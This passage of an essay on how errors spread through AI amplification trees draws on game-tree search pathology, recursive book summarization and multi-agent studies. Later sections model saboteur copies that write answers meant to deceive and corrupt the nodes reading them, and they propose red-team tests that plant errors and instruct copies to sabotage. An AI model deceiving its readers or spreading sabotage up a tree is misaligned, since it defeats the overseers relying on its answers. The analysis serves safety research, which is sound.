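Chess programs use the same alternation, because a player needs one good move against every reply. A program looks a few moves ahead, estimates who is winning in each position it reaches, and passes these estimates up the tree. It takes the highest value on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's, a method called minimax. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Dana Nau (1983) proved that looking further ahead can lead to worse moves, though programmers had assumed it leads to better ones. If there are enough possible moves per turn and the estimates depend little on one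 another, a deeper search makes it more likely that all moves receive the same top score, leaving the program to choose at random.

Nau also tested this on two simple games. In the first, each square of a board randomly contains a 1 or a −1. The players take turns cutting the board into strips and keeping one strip, until one square is left, which decides the winner. The program estimated each position from the share of favourable squares. In a seven-move game with five choices per turn, guessing between a winning and a losing move would have been right half the time. The program chose correctly 59 percent of the time when it looked one move ahead, but only 54 percent when it looked five moves ahead.

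The second game had the same rules, but its squares depended on values that accumulated along the path of moves, so positions that shared most of their history were similar. Looking five moves ahead instead of one raised the program's accuracy in this game from 97 to almost 100 percent.

This similarity is one reason the problem is uncommon in real games. A chess position changes only a little with each move, so a player who is far ahead usually stays ahead, and a wrong estimate in one position rarely reverses the evaluation of the whole group.

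Another reason is that real games can end early. Nau reports Judea Pearl's result that, in a class of games like the first one, each further move of search has to reduce the error of the estimates by more than half to avoid the problem. When Pearl added random early endings, the problem disappeared. A program can recognize a checkmate with certainty, so such positions provide reliable information at many depths. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) also compares two versions of a program. Deeper search worsened play in the version that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not in the version that recognized them at several levels.

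Estimates may also be better later in a game. According to *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005), this is enough to remove the problem without any other special property of the game.

Looking further ahead sometimes makes decisions worse in real games too. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found situations in all three games where this happened. The effect was strongest when there were many choices per turn, neighbouring positions had little in common and estimates could take only a few values.

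Averaging doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Some modern game programs score each position by averaging the results of the lines they have explored from it. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed that these programs can also get worse with more search. They invented games in which a winning player often has only one move that keeps the win. If the program keeps exploring the bad moves too, the averages for a won position and a lost one become nearly equal. Positions with so few good moves are common in chess. In 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning.

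Nodes in an amplification tree can partly control these conditions. They can ask for an estimate with reasons instead of a "yes" or "no", which gives answers many more possible values. They can also look for facts that someone can check at every level, which would act like early endings. But each node has ten subquestions, which often have little to do with one another. For example, knowing the price of a timing belt hardly helps predict whether the car will rust.

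### Answers written to be believed

The bad answers considered so far are accidental. If a saboteur writes an answer to deceive or convert its reader, s could be much higher than for ordinary mistakes.

Suppose the overseer makes an ordinary mistake once in 10,000 questions, and readers pass on one mistake in 20. Mistakes then spoil the standard tree's final answer once in 5,000 runs. Suppose a node also turns into a saboteur once in 100 million questions, which gives the tree about eleven saboteurs. If each saboteur has an 80 percent chance of turning its reader into another, the root has a 78 percent chance of becoming one. Sabotage causes nearly all the risk in this example, even though it starts ten thousand times less often than mistakes do.

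The result is very different if a saboteur can deceive its reader but can't make the reader a saboteur too. The reader then writes an honest but wrong answer. If that answer spreads like any other mistake, the eleven saboteurs spoil the final answer only about once in 6 million times. Whether sabotage is contagious therefore matters far more here than how often it starts. Short messages should make contagion harder, as Udell argued, while self-repairing patterns like those discussed under attractors would make it easier.

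A saboteur at the bottom of the tree also knows too little to plan much. The copy pricing the timing belt doesn't know what the price is for, so it can't work out which price would change the decision. It would have to corrupt the copy that reads its answer, which knows slightly more, and hope that copy corrupts its own reader, and so on up the tree.

However, an honest reader may make a lie more convincing by combining it with correct answers. If a reader adds a false price to nine correct figures in a repair estimate, the next node sees only the total and has less reason to be suspicious than the node that saw the price.

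### Errors that fool every copy

In the recursion, each handover is an independent chance to stop an error. This is doubtful when every reader is a copy of the same person, because if one copy misses an error, the next probably will too.

Suppose nine errors in ten always stop at the first reader and the tenth always gets through, at every level. At the first handover, s averages 1/10, which is exactly the threshold. A tree with 1,100 failures then contains about 111 errors that get through every level, so the final answer is practically certain to be wrong. If every error instead had a one-in-ten chance of getting through at each step, the standard tree would give a corrupted final answer once in 100,000 times.

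An error that always gets through could come from a mistaken belief that every copy shares, such as the belief that bad luck evens out. These errors limit what readers can catch, just as shared failures limit what voting can correct, and the two may often be the same.

### Errors in a tree of book summaries

OpenAI built one of the few real trees of this kind. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to summarize whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually three levels above the book's text.

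The best model's summaries were sometimes good. Readers who had read the whole book gave more than 5 percent of them six out of seven. But full-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than any individual summarizing step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate at each level. They also found that more training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up, as one would expect if quality passes upwards.

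Some errors came from lost context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

Summarizing removes most unimportant errors, because each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten. If a false statement survived as often as any other statement, s would be between 0.1 and 0.2. With 10 to 13 summaries per group, bs would be between 1 and 2.6, at or above the threshold. But summarizers keep what seems important, and a marriage proposal seems much more important than a dance, so the error is more likely to survive than the fact it replaced.

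Nothing in the training encouraged the model to repair such errors. The human raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so a summary that faithfully repeated a false statement could get full marks. Wu and colleagues thought letting raters consult the original book might have helped, but the models of the time could not read enough text at once. Modern models can read a whole novel, so when a task has a source text, a node could check a surprising claim against it instead of trusting the summary.

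The ratings don't provide a value for s. They reflect missing events and poor coherence as well as false statements. A low score for a whole book also doesn't show how many handovers any particular error survived.

### Errors in teams of AI agents

Recursive language models are the closest recent equivalent of an amplification tree, but with a single level of recursion, an error has to pass through only one handover to reach the root. The drop in accuracy at two levels, mentioned earlier, might come from errors passed upwards or from splitting a problem that one model could have solved better alone.

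In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of the second problem. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and computing budget. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were visible at a glance. But on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent.

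The study's best-known finding is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a coordinator amplify them only 4.4 times. These figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not the probability that an agent passes on an error. Kim and colleagues estimated them from records of what the agents did. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* lists its own theoretical factors alongside these figures, although its factors compare chances of failure. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates on whole tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Their measure of error amplification also didn't help to predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

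The results on checking are more relevant. Independent teams, which just joined their agents' outputs, had a factual error rate 4.6 percent higher than a single agent's. In teams where a coordinator or other agents checked the work, it was 22.7 percent lower on average. This improvement is small for a deep tree. If a node with ten subanswers stopped only 23 percent of bad ones, s would be 0.77 and bs would be 7.7. The comparison is rough because the study didn't follow individual errors and its largest teams had nine agents.

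*From Spark to Fire* (2026) does model how an error spreads from agent to agent. It borrows the mathematics of epidemics. If β is the rate at which an agent picks up an error from another, δ is the rate at which agents drop it again, and ρ is a measure of how densely the agents are connected, an error grows at first when

βρ > δ.

The model fitted the observed spread closely in several arrangements of agents. One version of the model gave β = 0.67 and δ = 0 for teams built around a central agent, and β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for teams in which every agent talked to every other. Errors spread more slowly in the second arrangement, but in both, agents almost never dropped an error they had accepted.

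A central agent can compare answers and reject the odd one out, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, or it can accept an error and pass it to everyone else. An amplification tree is less exposed to this danger because answers travel upwards only once and can't circulate. For the same reason, the epidemic condition doesn't apply directly to a tree, and bs replaces βρ. The low values of δ are still discouraging, since they suggest that language models rarely reconsider what another agent has told them.

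### Planting errors in a tree

Developers could settle much of this by planting errors and watching where they stop. They would start with trees of six levels below the root, built on questions whose answers they already know, and save every message. Then they would:

1. pick a node at a chosen depth and replace its answer with a bad one;
2. rerun the nodes between it and the root, with all the other saved answers unchanged;
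3. answer any new follow-up questions that those nodes ask;
4. rerun the same nodes with the original answer, since the result might have changed by chance.

This takes little compute, because an error on the bottom level has only six nodes above it. Not counting follow-up questions, 10,000 planted errors would take about 120,000 model calls, roughly a tenth of what a single tree of this size requires.

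The developers should record how far each error gets as well as whether it reaches the root. If each of 10,000 errors had an independent 30 percent chance of surviving each handover, about 3,000, 900, 270, 81, 24 and 7 would remain after the six steps. If the count instead fell to 1,000 and stayed there, a tenth of the errors would be getting past every copy. Testing single handovers would not reveal this difference, which could determine whether a tree with three more levels is safe.

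The kind of error matters as much as the depth. Simple slips, such as a price of 140 euros instead of 410, would probably stop spreading soonest. Real failures from the developers' earlier tests would be more informative because they include mistakes the overseer is prone to make. To test sabotage, the developers could instruct some copies to change the final answer by sending any message they like, then check whether the next node was deceived or had itself stopped cooperating. A high rate of contagion would be strong evidence against large trees, but a low rate would be weaker evidence in their favour because a rare failure input might produce a more persuasive saboteur than any instruction can.
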